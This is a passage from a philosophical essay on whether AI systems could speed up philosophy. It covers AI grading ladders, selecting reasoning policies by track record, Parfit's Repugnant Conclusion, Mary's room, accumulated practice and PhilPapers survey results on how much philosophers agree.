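Carlsmith thinks philosophy, and especially ethics, may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. Forecasters can test their methods on events that happen soon, whereas moral philosophers can see where opinion has settled but not whether it is correct. He also takes seriously the possibility that ethics has no objectively correct method, in which case people may want AIs to reason as they themselves would. Human judgement would then be part of the standard, but it would be the judgement people would endorse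 after careful reflection, which might differ from person to person. A quick grade is weak evidence of what they would endorse.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes having each generation of AIs grade the next, to get beyond the level of human graders. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with its conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion could count against the reasoning. The method's success depends on how well each generation can judge work that is better than its own.

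A simple model shows what happens if that ability declines. In each round, a judge picks the next generation from two candidates, one a step better than the current generation and the other a step worse. If the judge picks the better candidate with probability *p*, the expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 steps. Suppose *p* starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.05 each round, because better philosophy is harder to judge, until the judge is only guessing.

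| Round | Chance of picking the better candidate | Expected gain (steps) | Total gain (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 9 onwards | 0.50 | 0 | 3.6 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, philosophical ability improves by 3.6 steps in eight rounds and then stops. The grades could keep rising because the judges still prefer some essays to others, perhaps for their style. Anyone who looked only at the grades wouldn't know that progress had ended in round eight.

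The result depends heavily on how fast *p* declines. If *p* fell by only 0.01 a round, the ladder would gain 16.4 steps over 40 rounds, and if *p* stayed at 0.9, the gains would never stop. But *p* could also fall below one half if candidates became so persuasive that judges tended to prefer the worse one. If *p* kept falling by 0.05 a round, all the progress would be gone after round 17.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ability to recognise good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to produce it. He thinks an abrupt end to this pattern would be a bit surprising, since it holds in other fields and seems to hold in philosophy. He may be right, but the ladder in the table can also fail gradually, if each generation's judgement improves more slowly than the work it has to judge. Carlsmith's experiment with planted mistakes could help detect this, since developers could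 test each generation of judges on such mistakes and stop when the scores fell.

Even if the judges' ability never declined, they might not lead the AIs to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian philosopher is neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. A process that rewards skill could then produce excellent defenders of both views. He replies that a competent enough biologist can see that the theory of evolution is true, so perhaps a competent enough philosopher can see which moral theory is true. But biologists had evidence from fossils and the distribution of species, and the dispute here is about what skill can achieve without such evidence. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubts that having AIs repeatedly evaluate each other works well enough.

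### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising approach. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad policies for forming beliefs. One AI might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to general principles. They might also differ in how much they favor simple theories over ones that fit the data closely. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the unverifiable questions to whichever did best.

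The plan's great advantage is that it uses real ground truth for the selection, but it assumes that the habits that lead to true answers in checkable fields also do so in philosophy. There is some reason to believe this. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear reasoning in general, with some rules of thumb, such as a preference for simple theories, taken from fields with objectively correct answers. An AI that often contradicts itself in mathematics or makes very overconfident forecasts is probably also unreliable on questions like free will.

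Checkable questions may not distinguish between the policies that matter. An AI that follows causal decision theory and one that follows evidential decision theory can both do the arithmetic in Newcomb's problem, and both will forecast that one-boxers end up richer. They could score identically in forecasting, physics and mathematics, yet the first would advise taking both boxes and the second would advise taking only one. Testing AIs on checkable questions would reliably eliminate poor reasoners, but it wouldn't show which of two good reasoners to choose if their disagreement never affects a checkable answer.

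Bentham's Bulldog points out that good reasoning in fields where answers can be checked might mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. He suggests taking a mixture of views from the best-performing AIs, so that no single constitution's quirks determine the result. This is a sensible precaution, but the mixture will still contain any error that all of those AIs share.

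Developers could test part of the assumption by choosing a constitution by its results in mathematics alone and seeing whether it also does best at forecasting. If the ranking of constitutions carried over between such different fields, developers would have more reason to expect it to carry over to philosophy. They would still be extrapolating, because both test fields provide feedback that philosophy lacks.

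### Agreement between AIs

Agreement among several AIs with different training is a natural reason to trust their answer more. Bentham's Bulldog recommends looking for such agreement on the ladder, and more generally trusting different methods where their results agree. Even partial agreement would be useful, since people could rely on the AIs where they agree and stay uncertain elsewhere.

A majority vote among several AIs can be much more accurate than a single AI if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose nine AIs answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if they share every error, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. Independence doesn't help if the typical AI is more often wrong than right. If nine independent AIs are each right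 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time.

Unanimous agreement can also be a sign that the AIs share errors, which makes it weaker evidence that their answer is right. Nine independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time would all agree only about 4% of the time, while nine that share every error would always agree. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the AIs share every error and a 90% chance that they are independent. After a unanimous answer, that person should raise the chance of shared errors to about 73%. The answer is then about 78% likely to be right, which isn't much better than the 70% for a single AI.

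AIs can share errors because they learn from much of the same human writing and developers may train them with similar graders. When Bentham's Bulldog considers whether an AI without feelings could understand why pain is bad, he answers that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. If he is right, agreement between AIs is weaker evidence, since they could all have picked up the same human mistake. Developers can measure shared errors in mathematics by checking whether different models give the same wrong answers, but they can't do this in philosophy when they don't know which answers are wrong.

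Genuinely different AIs, on the other hand, might not agree. According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and the disagreements will never end in a body of settled truths. This claim is too strong for Newcomb's problem, which dates only from the 1960s, but fair for free will. If AIs came to agree about free will, it could be because they reason better than people do, or because their training left out some of the variety that keeps people arguing. To tell which, we would need to know how the AIs differed from each other.

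A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposes a weaker test, in which researchers would build a variety of better and better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with careful human reasoning. The models wouldn't have to give the same answer, as long as each rated the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replies that the models might all fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet and so nobody would test. He would prefer to bring together the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe environment, with no time pressure, and let them decide how much to delegate to AI. That might well be safer, but it would give up much of the speed that made AI philosophy attractive.

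### What people know without checking

Optimists can reply that these arguments would also rule out much of what people already know, because nobody can check it. Bentham's Bulldog gives the examples that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. He adds philosophical examples, such as that logical positivism is false and that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, is the wrong moral theory. He argues that people know these things even though evolution gave them philosophical ability only as a by-product of general intelligence, and that AI could plausibly mimic whatever lets people know them. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

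The example of the stars is encouraging for Shulman's plan, which relies on methods that work on checkable questions continuing to work elsewhere. Nobody can check on a star that has left the visible universe, but astronomers believe in it because of theories they have tested on stars they can see, and their method has an excellent record. The example supports less than it seems to, because it doesn't show that people do well when their method has no record.

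Another possible explanation for people's philosophical knowledge is that some of the facts depend on people. If moral truth consists of what people would value under ideal conditions, it isn't surprising that they have some insight into it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain knowledge about whether God exists or what time is like, because human attitudes don't settle those questions. He is right that they don't, but philosophers disagree deeply about both, so it is hard to name an answer that people clearly know.

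Disagreement also limits what an AI could gain by mimicking human reasoning. Philosophers using the same general intelligence disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. If there is a right answer, one camp is wrong, and an AI that reproduced human philosophical ability would presumably reproduce human mistakes too. To do better, developers would need a way to grade reasoning so they could select for the better kind.

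His philosophical examples are more relevant. The logical positivists' principle about meaning seems to be neither true by definition nor testable by observation, so by its own standard it is meaningless. An AI that was good at deducing consequences could find that problem without any feedback. Average utilitarianism doesn't contradict itself in this way, but it implies that if everyone alive were being tortured, creating more people who were tortured very slightly less would be an improvement. Most people reject the theory because they find this implication intuitively unacceptable. An AI without that intuition could work out the implication perfectly and accept it.

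## The objection that philosophy needs more than inference

If an AI accepted what average utilitarianism implies about torture, any fault would lie in its premises, not its logic. Critics of the idea that AI could do philosophy quickly argue that a system with perfect inference could still lack four things: sound starting points, experiences of its own, contact with the physical world, and the practical knowledge that people build up over generations. Each gap would limit the speed-up in a different way.

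### Starting points and the mere addition argument

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether extra people can make up for a lower quality of life. He compares several possible populations, all made up of people whose lives are well worth living. The table illustrates his diagrams with invented numbers.

| Population | Who exists | Quality of each life | Total (billions) |
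|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people | 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | 10 billion people as in A, and 10 billion others | 100 and 50 | 1,500 |
| B | 20 billion people | 80 | 1,600 |

In A+, the two groups live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed. Neither group affects the other, and the inequality between them is bad luck rather than injustice. Parfit thinks most people will hold three beliefs about these populations:

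1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have good lives, and their existence harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+. Moving from A+ to B costs each better-off person 20 points and gives each worse-off person 30, so it increases both total well-being and equality.
3. B is worse than A, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

These beliefs contradict each other, so, as Parfit puts it, "at least one belief must go". If B is worse than A and better than A+, then A+ must be worse than A. But the first belief was that A+ is not worse than A.

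Someone who gives up the third belief then faces the same argument about B and an even larger population. With these numbers, each round doubles the population and cuts the quality of life by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 21 quadrillion people, and the quality of each life has fallen from 100 to less than 1. Parfit imagines such lives as painless but drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". He gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that some such population would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

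A careful reasoner could still resist the chain, because "not worse than" isn't always transitive when some populations are hard to compare. Parfit's second argument avoids this problem by using only steps that seem to be improvements. The first step raises both groups in A+ to level 105 and adds a vast number of groups at level 45. Then the best-off people repeatedly give up a little so that an equally large, worse-off group can gain much more. After enough steps of these two kinds, everyone has a life barely worth living.

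This is the kind of work AI could speed up enormously. An AI that found the second argument would have closed off an escape route from the first one. It could also list the remaining ways out and what each would cost:

| What to give up | What that commits a person to |
|---|---|
| A+ is not worse than A | It was bad in itself that the extra people ever lived, though their lives were good and harmed nobody |
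| B is better than A+ | Small losses to the best-off matter more than larger gains to equally many worse-off people |
| B is worse than A | A first step towards the Repugnant Conclusion |
| "Better than" is transitive | A is better than B and B is better than A+, but A is not better than A+ |

Parfit warns against rejecting one of three conflicting beliefs merely because it conflicts with the other two, since the same objection applies to each. To give up one of them honestly, a person has to find it implausible without thinking about the rest of the argument, and further deduction can't supply that judgement.

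A small calculation shows how perfect reasoners could end up disagreeing more. Suppose Ruth and Tom have slightly different confidence in the three beliefs, and each treats them as independent until they notice the contradiction. Ruth's initial probability that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 60%. Once she sees that they can't all be true, she sets that probability to zero and scales up the other possibilities in proportion. Tom does the same with his own numbers.

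| Belief | Ruth before | Ruth after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is not worse than A | 90% | 75% | 70% | 25% |
| B is better than A+ | 95% | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| B is worse than A | 70% | 25% | 90% | 75% |

Ruth and Tom both accepted all three beliefs at first. Now Ruth rejects the third and Tom rejects the first, and their disagreement about each of those two has grown from 20 points to 50. Neither has made a mistake, and doing the calculation a million times faster would not make them agree.

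### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have a standard method for deciding what to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in light of relevant argument and theory. A philosopher starts with her considered judgements about cases, looks for principles that explain and extend them, and compares those principles with rivals. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until all her principles and judgements agree.

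Ruth and Tom could both follow this method and reach different equilibria. This is less surprising given that philosophers have defended the method as an account of justification rather than of truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On one version, a person has reached the best equilibrium when she no longer feels inclined to revise anything. A faster reasoner would reach that point sooner but could still be mistaken. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that this could happen to an AI that starts with the wrong beliefs, since careful reflection might make them consistent without correcting them.

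In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019) defend the method but take this objection seriously, calling it "garbage in, garbage out". Critics complain that the method offers no principled reason to trust some inputs over others. Some philosophers respond by giving intuitive moral judgements their own authority, which other considerations can still override. This would answer the complaint for a person with good intuitions, but it would make the choice of intuitions for an AI even more important.

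A better reply is that people can reason about their starting points too. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a statement by 29 authors, mainly philosophers and economists, who agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, although they disagree about why. Some argue that the feeling of repugnance is unreliable because people can't intuitively grasp very large numbers and are bad at seeing how many small amounts add up. People may also imagine themselves among the population and selfishly prefer the smaller, happier one, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life.

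If this is right, an AI might have better starting points than people do. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people neglect the scale of a problem when they can't visualise it, and he expects a superintelligence to lack such biases. The AI's developers might also favour ways of reasoning that have done well on questions with checkable answers.

But Parfit (2016) answered that even if people can't adequately imagine large numbers, they understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better. That belief isn't an estimate, so a better grasp of quintillions wouldn't correct it. Psychologists could show that people misjudge large numbers in other settings, but deciding whether the belief about these lives is an example of that error would take a further judgement. A critic could also look for biases behind the first two beliefs.

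Parfit himself changed his mind about how much weight to give the feeling. His 1986 essay ended by suggesting that a change might be for the worse, despite large net benefits, if it destroyed one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. He called this view Perfectionism and admitted that it sometimes seemed crazy to him. Late in his career, as Zuber and colleagues report, he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because implausible conclusions alone don't justify rejecting strong arguments. An AI could have suggested a hundred alternatives to Perfectionism in an afternoon, but it is much less clear that it could have shortened the decades Parfit took to rethink what counts as a good reason for rejecting an argument.

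If the objection about starting points holds, AI would speed up ethics a great deal until it had no useful work left to do. Within weeks, people might have a nearly complete map of the consistent positions in population ethics and the unwelcome conclusions each one commits them to. This would be remarkable progress in understanding, but it would only shorten the list of positions that could be true, and a faster system would produce the same list sooner without narrowing it further.

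### Experience

In his 1982 paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour, light and the brain. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. He concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts.

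Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but an earlier step in his argument matters more for AI. Mary reasons flawlessly from a complete physical description of color vision and still can't work out what red looks like. If that is possible, a system that has learned about pain only from text might be unable to work out what pain feels like, however long it thinks. It would arguably be worse off than Mary, who has at least seen black and white.

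What an AI would lack depends on what Mary gains when she first sees red. David Lewis argued that she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but no new fact. On his account, an AI could know all the facts about pain without being able to imagine it. Others think she grasps a fact she already knew through a new concept, one that only experience can give. Daniel Dennett denied that she would be surprised. He argued that people who find the story convincing haven't really imagined knowing everything physical about colour. If he is right, a sufficiently well-informed AI need not lack anything. Jackson himself later accepted physicalism and rejected his own conclusion.

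Even on Lewis's account, the loss could matter in ethics. Parfit dismisses Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets more happiness out of any resource than everyone else would lose. He argues that such a life would have to be millions of times more worth living than anyone else's, and that nobody can test a principle on a case they can't imagine. People can imagine a life of muzak and potatoes, so he allows them to test principles on that. By his standard, an AI that couldn't imagine any life from the inside couldn't run such tests and could only use the results of tests people had already run.

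Bentham's Bulldog thinks the intuitions AIs pick up from human text may be good enough, and notes that current models' answers already match the human intuition that pointless, intense pain is bad. His reply works well for familiar cases. Someone blind from birth can learn that pink is more like red than like green, and can use that fact in an argument as well as anyone else.

The reply is weaker when people disagree or may be wrong. Parfit describes a choice between a "Century of Ecstasy", a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a "Drab Eternity", an endless life that is always barely worth living. He thinks the century would be the better future for him and expects many people to agree. Others would call this a mistake, because each drab day has some small value, so endless drab days must eventually be worth more than any finite amount. An AI could learn both positions from text.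 But to find out whether people prefer the century because they understand what ecstasy is like or because they are bad at adding up small amounts, it would have to rely on the same judgements that are in doubt.

Nobody has lived through a drab eternity, so people are not much better placed than an AI to judge one. But they do know what boredom and joy are like, and can try to extrapolate. It is therefore easier for a system that has inherited human judgements to repeat a moral consensus than to correct it.

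Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if philosophers need consciousness to answer some questions, developers should build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. He says that even views that tie consciousness to what a mind is made of normally allow for conscious digital minds of the right kind. Some prominent views leave less room for such minds. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, and its supporters deny that ordinary digital computers could have much consciousness, even if they simulated a brain perfectly.

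Even if conscious AI is possible, its developers would need a way to tell whether they had built it, because an unconscious system trained on human writing could describe pain just as fluently. Whether a given machine is conscious is one of the conceptual questions that people hoped AI would help answer. A conscious AI might also enjoy and dislike very different things from people, and so start with different intuitions. And if it had to suffer to understand why suffering is bad, developers would need a moral justification for making it suffer before they could consult it.

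The objection from experience applies to only part of philosophy. An AI doesn't need to have felt pain to solve Newcomb's problem or to do most of logic and formal epistemology. In ethics and the philosophy of mind, people could keep judging cases while AIs did the rest of the work. If judging cases takes up 10% of a project's time today, AI could still make the project up to ten times faster.

### The world

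Optimists expect AI to make fast progress in philosophy because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Two influential philosophers have doubted that philosophy differs that much from science.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp boundary between claims that are true because of what words mean and claims that depend on facts about the world. He argued that scientists never test a claim by itself. When a prediction fails, they learn only that at least one of many beliefs is wrong, and they can keep any one belief by changing others. By the same reasoning, no belief is immune to revision. Quine pointed out that people had even proposed revising a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

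A scientist whose prediction has failed is therefore in much the same position as someone facing Parfit's three beliefs. Both know that they must give up one of their beliefs but not which one, though the scientist can make another prediction.

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people largely agree on how to sort new examples into analytic and synthetic statements, which would be strange if there were no distinction to draw. Even without a sharp boundary, questions could differ greatly in how much they depend on observation. No one can think of an experiment that bears on Newcomb's problem, but experiments on anaesthesia bear fairly directly on theories of consciousness. The speed of philosophy depends much more on how often philosophers have to wait for an observation than on whether one could ever change their minds.

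Timothy Williamson, who wrote *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Philosophers build models, compare theories for simplicity and explanatory power, and make gradual progress through the work of many people. Williamson also denies that they need a special faculty for judging imaginary cases. When someone considers what a person in a thought experiment would know, she relies on the same ability she uses to work out what would have happened if she had missed the bus. She developed that ability through experience of the world, even if no particular observation supports her answer.

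If Williamson is right, philosophy should look less mysterious to AI developers. Dai disagrees. He notes that philosophy has no formal account of good reasoning comparable to axiomatic set theory in mathematics or Solomonoff induction (an idealised rule for making predictions that favours simple explanations) in science. He is right about that, but scientists made enormous progress before anyone formalised induction, so an AI might also learn to do philosophy without a formal account of it. The bigger problem for the optimist is that even if philosophy is a science, it doesn't get the feedback that other sciences get.

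Experimental philosophers have shown that philosophy can use at least one kind of feedback. They run surveys and experiments to find out what people's intuitions are and what affects them. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students a story about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob is unaware that someone had stolen the Buick and Jill had replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Most philosophers say that Bob's belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge. About a quarter of the Western students said that Bob knew Jill drives an American car, compared with more than half of those with East Asian backgrounds.

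This seemed to be a serious problem for a method that relies on intuitions, but other researchers failed to find the same difference. In 2017, Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that most people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States agreed with philosophers about cases of this kind. Other results are less favourable to philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The order even affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

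Nobody could have reached these results by reasoning alone. They show which intuitions are widely shared and which depend on irrelevant details, which is useful evidence about the inputs to reflective equilibrium. But they don't show which intuitions are true, because an intuition that people everywhere share, regardless of the order in which they read the cases, could still be an error built into the human mind.

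Optimists who compare philosophy to science face a dilemma. If the two are similar, an AI that is good at science should be good at philosophy too, but philosophy will also involve some of the waiting that science does. If they are very different, philosophy may avoid the waiting, but success in science is poor evidence that AI will be good at it. Optimists could instead compare philosophy to mathematics, where AIs do well and nobody waits for experiments. But this comparison only works if the two fields are alike in how people check results, which is where they differ most.

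Waiting for experiments is a smaller problem than it seems, because different parts of philosophy depend on very different experiments, and some are quick. Suppose a philosopher spends one month of a two-year project collecting survey responses, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. The project would then take a little over five weeks, making it about 20 times faster. A project on consciousness that spends half its time waiting for brain experiments would speed up far less. The more serious half of the dilemma is whether AI will be good at philosophy at all.

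### Ideal reasoning and the clarification of language

In *Constructing the World* (2012), David Chalmers defends a view he calls scrutability, which is close to the opposite of Quine's. Suppose someone knew every truth about physics, every truth about what conscious beings experience, which person and time in the world were their own, and that this was everything. Chalmers argues that an ideal reasoner could work out all other truths from this limited base without further observation. Given the position of every particle and the content of every experience, such a reasoner could tell where the rivers are, who won each election and whether water is H₂O.

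If the scrutability thesis extends to every part of philosophy, reasoning can reach an answer to every well-posed philosophical question. This would be good news for AI, because lacking some special faculty would not put the truth permanently out of a reasoner's reach. But the thesis is about an ideal reasoner. Chalmers sets aside all the ordinary limits on memory, attention and time, and his reasoner makes no mistakes and has all the concepts it needs. It can also recognise some truths without deriving them from anything, so "reasoning" here covers more than inference. A critic who thinks that AIs will have the wrong starting points can therefore accept the thesis and deny that such an AI is an ideal reasoner.

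The limits that Chalmers sets aside are large. If every philosophical claim faced 20 plausible objections, each with 20 plausible replies, and so on, there would be 64 million lines of argument after six rounds and about 10 trillion after ten. A real AI has to decide which lines to pursue, and it might miss the one that matters. Scrutability is a thesis about what an ideal reasoner could know, not about how long a real one would take.

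Chalmers's base also includes truths about experience. A reasoner who began with only the physical truths, like Mary, would lack that part of the base, and Chalmers has long argued that nobody could deduce the truths about consciousness from the physical ones. His thesis therefore does little to answer the objection from experience.

The philosophers considered so far mostly assume that philosophy aims to discover truths. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought its job was to clarify language and remove confusions, not to construct theories. Present AI systems can contribute more to philosophy on this view than on any of the others. Language models learn from vast records of how people use words, and people already use them to criticise and clarify writing. A system could show millions of people in seconds that two sides of a dispute use "free" in different senses, without an experiment or an agreed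 theory of free will.

Population ethics gives this approach some support. Zuber and colleagues mention the argument that the Repugnant Conclusion may be ill-defined, because it isn't clear what "a life worth living" means outside a particular context. But clarification doesn't remove the whole problem. Parfit explains at the start that he is asking whether one outcome is worse than another, not whether anyone acts wrongly. Readers who understand him perfectly still find all three beliefs plausible and can't keep them all. If Wittgenstein is right, AI may soon speed up philosophy greatly, but largely because his view sets aside the questions on which progress looked hardest.

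### Accumulated practice

Some knowledge takes a long time to acquire because it comes from seeing how things turn out. Rudolf Laine develops this idea in essays that took first place among 90 entries to a competition, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. He distinguishes two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through the options on the spot, as a chess player does when calculating moves. Amortised optimisation means applying the results of past data and computation, as a grandmaster does when a move looks right. Laine thinks much of what people call wisdom is amortised optimisation.

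One of his examples is manioc, a South American root that can be poisonous. People who depend on it have traditionally prepared it by a long, laborious process. A clever newcomer might find that boiling seems to work just as well and saves hours a day. But the remaining poison could take many years to make people ill, and by then nobody would connect the illness with the change. A quick experiment would therefore miss the reason for the long process, which even the people who follow it can't explain.

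Philosophy may depend on knowledge that comes from long experience. A moral or political principle can withstand every objection in a seminar and still have bad results when people live by it for a generation. Experienced philosophers also develop a sense of which lines of argument are unproductive, often without being able to say how they know. If good judgement comes from years of feedback, an AI can't derive it through reasoning alone.

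Language models complicate this objection because, as Laine says, they are also products of amortised optimisation. Training condenses a large record of human thought and experience into a model, which can also search through new options. An AI philosopher would therefore start with much of what earlier generations learned, at least where they wrote it down.

Laine also uses a simple model to ask whether accumulated knowledge will matter less as thinking speeds up. He treats the stock of past results as the sum of all earlier thinking, with older results gradually losing their relevance. In one version, thinking grows at a continuous rate *g* per year and old results lose relevance at a rate *k*. The stock, measured in years of thinking at the current pace, then settles at

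stock ÷ current thinking = 1 / (*g* + *k*)

If thinking grows by 2% a year and 3% of accumulated knowledge is lost each year, the stock of knowledge is worth 20 years of thinking at the current rate. If thinking grew 25-fold every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for the number of AI researchers, *g* would be about 3.2 and the stock would be worth less than four months. Accumulated knowledge would then matter much less, but it would still have some value.

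In the model, the stock grows as fast as people and machines can think. Laine recognises that chance discoveries and events also add to it, but he leaves them out because he expects them to stay constant or increase with deliberate effort. That expectation is doubtful for the cases that best support the objection. People learned about manioc because some of them became ill over many years, and a thousand times as much thinking would not have sped up the illness. If a social norm takes 20 years to show its effects and needs five rounds of correction, getting it right would take a century, and AI could shorten only the thinking between rounds.

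David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, doubts that amortised optimisation explains wisdom. He points out that following tradition is wise in some cases and foolish in others, although both involve amortised optimisation. Many ideas also survive because they spread well, whether or not they benefit the people who hold them. For Manley, a wise person understands why a practice deserves trust and can give reasons that others can examine. In the best case, people know that generations before them improved their method of making arrows, and that they are unlikely to do better from scratch.

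His objection makes explicit reasoning central again, which is encouraging for AI, but it also raises the question of how far to trust philosophical tradition. Hunters learned whether their arrows worked, but a habit of argument may have survived for centuries only because each generation of teachers taught it to the next. Where philosophy has had no outside feedback, its accumulated practice is a weaker guide than traditional methods of processing manioc, and an AI would lose less by ignoring it. Laine's account therefore fits political philosophy and practical ethics better than it fits Newcomb's problem.

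AIs whose wisdom nobody can explain would also have a practical drawback, because their errors would be harder to find. The essay *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* recommends that early systems be "smart but not wise". They would reason in careful steps that people, or narrower AIs, could check, while people continued to rely on their own moral intuitions. But people would then have to keep working on every question that depends on an intuition, which would reduce the speed-up.

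Laine suggests that AIs might eventually build up a culture of their own, much faster than people do. Developers can copy a system once it has learned something, so the best performer at a task could quickly replace all the others. With arrows, developers could copy the systems whose arrows hit the target, but they would need another test for philosophy. If they copied the systems whose arguments other AIs rated as convincing, thousands of generations might pass in a year without anyone checking the ideas against their consequences. Waiting to see how people fared under a new principle for raising children would make each generation of AIs take about as long as a human one.

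## What the record of human philosophy shows

Philosophers have judged one another's arguments for centuries, mostly without any outside check on their conclusions. Their record gives some idea of what extra thinking achieves without new data, though only for thinkers of human ability.

### What philosophers believe

The best figures on agreement among philosophers come from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the online index PhilPapers. In November 2009 they asked the faculty of 99 leading departments, most in English-speaking countries, thirty multiple-choice questions, and 931 people (about 47%) answered. Other people could also take the survey, which brought the total to 3,226, but the 2009 figures below cover only the 931.

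In October 2020 Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, a broader group than in 2009, to take their survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. To measure change, they compared the 2009 answers with those of the 648 new respondents who worked at departments like the ones surveyed in 2009.

| Question | 2009 | 2020 | Chance that two philosophers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 31%, one box 21% | Two boxes 31%, one box 20% | 52%, then 52% |
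| God | Atheism 73%, theism 15% | Atheism 74%, theism 13% | 72%, then 75% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism 59%, incompatible but real 14%, doesn't exist 12% | 63%, 13%, 10% | 53%, then 57% |
| Mind | Physicalism 57%, non-physicalism 27% | Physicalism 57%, non-physicalism 26% | 56%, then 57% |
| Basis of ethics | Duties 26%, consequences 24%, virtues 18% | 23%, 21%, 18% | 34%, then 34% |

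The percentages don't add up to 100 because some people combined answers, rejected the options or didn't know the topic. The last column, calculated from the survey figures, gives the chance that two randomly picked philosophers chose the same answer, counting only those who chose one of the listed answers. The lowest this chance can be is 50% with two answers and 33% with three. Philosophers agree barely more often than the minimum on Newcomb's problem and the basis of ethics.

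Agreement about free will and God rose a little. But in samples of this size, chance alone could move support for an answer by four or five points, and no leading answer in the table moved that far.

Bourget and Chalmers measured change by "swing", which is how much an answer gained relative to the average of the listed answers. Two-boxing had a swing of half a point in eleven years. The largest swing on any of the thirty questions was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every conversation. The swing of 6.7 points towards non-classical logic wasn't convergence, because support for non-classical logic rose by less than two points while classical logic lost nearly twelve, mostly to answers other than these two. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers, which may explain part of that loss.

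The people who took both surveys didn't change their minds much either. Most of the swings were below two points, and there was none on Newcomb's problem. The largest was 5.9 points, away from diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On some questions they moved in the opposite direction from the departments. Belief in a priori knowledge, for example, rose in the departments but fell slightly among those who answered twice. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference to younger philosophers who hadn't taken the first survey. Eleven years is a short time, but where a view spreads mainly through newcomers, agreement might take a generation even if AI produced a decisive argument for it tomorrow.

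If thinking harder about a question led people to the same answer, specialists should agree more than other philosophers do. Decision theorists favour two-boxing more strongly than other philosophers. But among specialists in the philosophy of religion who chose an answer, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. By the calculation in the table, two such specialists would agree about God 66% of the time, and two non-specialists 72%. Religious people may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, and two-boxers decision theory, so the survey can't show how much studying a question changes people's answers.

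### Chalmers on why philosophy converges less

Low agreement in one year doesn't show that philosophers have failed to converge, because people tend to call a question big when they disagree about it. Chalmers therefore asks how much agreement has grown on the questions that were big at the start of a period, and compares this with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Measuring this properly would require surveys from 1809 and 1909, which nobody carried out.

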